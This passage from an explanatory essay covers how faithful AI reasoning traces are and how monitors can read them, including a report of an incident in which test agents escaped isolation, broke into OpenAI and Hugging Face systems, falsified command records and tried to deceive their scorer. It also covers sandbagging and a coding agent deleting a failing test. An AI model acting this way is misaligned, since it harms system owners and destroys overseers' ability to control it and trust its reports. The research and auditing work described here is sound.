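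Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They recommend that researchers test whether a trace is faithful before relying on it as an explanation, and report the result. They still support using traces for communication and monitoring. They are most concerned about high-stakes fields. In their survey, 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous systems made central claims that depended on faithful traces. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a road sign. If its trace reports no obstacles ahead, engineers may try to fix object detection when the fault is in classification.

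They also distinguish failures by what a reader can still learn from the trace:

- If a hint determined the answer and the trace argues for that answer on other grounds, the trace is actively misleading.
- If a trace gives the longest side of a right triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment, the answer may be right even though the written route is wrong. A careful reader can spot this without access to the model.
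- If the model used a shortcut that the trace leaves out, Barez and colleagues call the trace incomplete rather than false, and useful once someone has validated it.

The last description seems too generous for one of their own examples, Claude's account of adding 36 and 59. Claude left out a shortcut and also falsely said it had carried the 1.

Korbak and colleagues see traces as an imperfect safety tool that is worth preserving. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) summarises their view that developers have this tool by luck and that nothing guarantees it will last. According to the paper, developers could lose it by training a model against a monitor that reads its traces, accidentally letting the traces affect the model's grades, or moving to models that reason in vectors instead of words. The paper adds poorly specified rewards as another possible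 cause.

These positions are mostly compatible, because the same person can check an answer and monitor the trace. The main disagreement is over whether developers should try to keep traces readable. Kambhampati and colleagues list the drive to make traces readable among the unhealthy effects of treating them as thoughts, and give DeepSeek's extra training to stop R1 from mixing languages as an example. For Korbak and colleagues, monitoring depends on readable traces. Which side is right depends largely on how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour from its traces, which researchers can measure.

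### Measuring monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts this definition and notes that the experimenter chooses the property, such as whether a hint changed the answer or whether a model is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities).

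The monitor is usually another language model. In the version that *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes, it reads the trace and some context about the task, but not the final answer. There are three kinds of test:

| Test | What the experimenter knows | What the monitor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A change to the prompt altered the model's behaviour | Recognise the influence of that change |
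| Process | Every solution has to use one of a few known routes, such as a particular physics theorem | Identify the steps the model took |
| Outcome property | The response has a certain property | Predict that property from the reasoning |

None of these tests requires the experimenter to know how the model computed its answer. In an intervention test, for example, the experimenter can tell whether a hint had an effect by comparing the model's answers with and without it. The monitor gets credit for detecting that effect, even if the rest of the trace is made up.

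For outcome properties, the score is the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases but leaves only 40% of innocent ones unflagged scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. One that flags everything scores zero, because its specificity is zero. The intervention tests use a version of the same measure, but the process tests count only sensitivity, so false alarms don't lower the score.

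*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a finding by Guan and colleagues that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. It applies their tests to a text diffusion model, which wrote less than an ordinary Gemma model on every test but was about as easy to monitor, so ease of monitoring doesn't depend on length alone. The diffusion model never misbehaved on the only openly available outcome-property test, so that test couldn't show whether a monitor would catch misbehavior.

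Other work with such measures shows why monitorability should be treated separately from a trace's other properties. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied models during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Monitorability improved with only some kinds of training data. The improvement coincided with less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt, and the paper found no sign that it came from answers depending more on the traces. Traces can therefore become better predictors of behaviour without influencing it more. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* also concludes that a monitor can miss what it is looking for even when the model needs its trace.

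A high score also doesn't prove that the monitor got its information from the trace. A monitor that is given the task might produce the right answer from the context alone. In the earlier study of hinted factual questions, a rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor. A fair test therefore compares the monitor with one that is given everything except the trace.

### What agents' traces added to a real investigation

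In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of language models that carry out tasks by running commands. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

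OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' unedited traces as well as their actions. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), uses both kinds of evidence:

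| Conclusion | Evidence from actions and messages | Evidence from traces |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | The messages and the recorded commands | Not needed |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of commands | Recorded results that don't fit the commands | Agents' comments on their own tests |
| Most agents joined mainly to learn how the test was scored | Many messages about work on the scorer | The main evidence for individual motives |
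| Agents knew the attack went beyond their task | Their instructions set limits, but actions can't show that they had those limits in mind | The main evidence |
| Agents almost never considered alerting people | Investigators found no attempt to do so | The only evidence about what they considered |
| Agents rarely set out to deceive people | A few misleading descriptions attached to malicious submissions | The main evidence |

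The traces were most useful for explaining behaviour that otherwise made little sense. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the string each task required as proof of success. OpenAI wasn't checking how they got it, so they could have submitted it and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Their traces and messages show that they had read the paper on the test and believed a scorer would examine how they got the string.

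The traces also support the claim that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A model could hardly write that without representing the limit in some form. This isn't evidence that the thought affected what the agent did next, and in most cases such thoughts seem to have changed little.

In a few cases, an agent's later action matched a concern it had stated. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be social engineering and asked the other agents for permission. One of them vetoed it, and the first agent dropped the idea. Someone who read only its first thoughts might have expected it to send the email.

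The figures on motives are less certain. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as interested in helping other agents, but the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not clearly describe an agent's malicious submission as deceptive.

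Conclusions about what the agents didn't think or intend are weaker still. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six real examples of agents considering whether to alert people, and none of those agents did so. METR's searches also found little reasoning about deceiving people, but METR says it can't rule out stronger examples. An early search for deception missed the falsified command records, which the investigators discovered later.

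The falsified records also mean that a log of actions isn't automatically more reliable than a trace. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The message board was a partial safeguard because it was a second record of the same events. The investigators searched the transcripts for the actions that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and found 93 of them.

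### From a trace to a conclusion

The value of a monitor's verdict depends on the monitor's error rates and on how common the problem is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coding agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and that a monitor reading the traces flags 70% of those runs and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Cheating | Honest | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 45 | 61% |
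| Not flagged | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |

A flag raises the chance of cheating from 10% to 61%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to conclude that the model cheated. A run without a flag still has a 3.4% chance of involving cheating. If the monitor caught only 25% of the cheating, that chance would be 8.1%, so an auditor could conclude very little from a clean trace. A detection rate that low is possible, since when hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, it acknowledged them in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Detection rates also usually come from planted cases, and a monitor may do worse on real ones.

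Correct steps can justify an answer even if the model didn't use them. Claude's account of carrying the 1, for example, proves that 36 + 59 = 95. But someone has to check the steps against the problem. In the hardest iGSM problems, about half of the invalid traces that led to correct answers contained no error a reader could have found from the trace alone.

An auditor with access to a model's internal states can get more evidence from them, but detectors such as VERITAS aren't yet accurate enough to clear an individual trace.

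For the table below, suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. Afterwards, every test passes, and an auditor reads the trace.

| What the auditor sees | What it supports | What it does not support | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The trace shows a harmful plan.** The agent writes that it could delete the failing test. | The agent considered cheating, so the run needs investigation. | That it deleted the test, or that this was its reason for anything it did. | Compare the test files before and after, using records the agent can't change. To see whether the plan mattered, remove it and rerun the agent from that point. |
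| **The trace shows nothing wrong.** It describes an ordinary repair. | Cheating is less likely, by an amount that depends on the monitor's detection rate. | That the repair was honest, or that the trace mentions everything that influenced the agent. | Inspect the changes to the program and the commands the agent ran. Test the monitor on known cases of cheating by the same model. |
| **The steps look correct.** The explanation of the bug makes sense. | If an expert or a program verifies every step, the repair is right, however the agent found it. | That the agent found the repair this way. If nobody has checked the steps, they don't establish that the repair works either. | Check the steps against the program itself, and run new tests that the agent hasn't seen. |
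| **The trace is long.** It runs to 40 pages. | A monitor has more to work with, which generally makes detection easier. | That the bug was hard, that the agent was careful, or that all the text affected the repair. As Li and colleagues found, a model can keep writing after its internal answer has settled. | Stop the trace at several points and ask for the repair. Compare its length with the same model's traces for similar bugs. |
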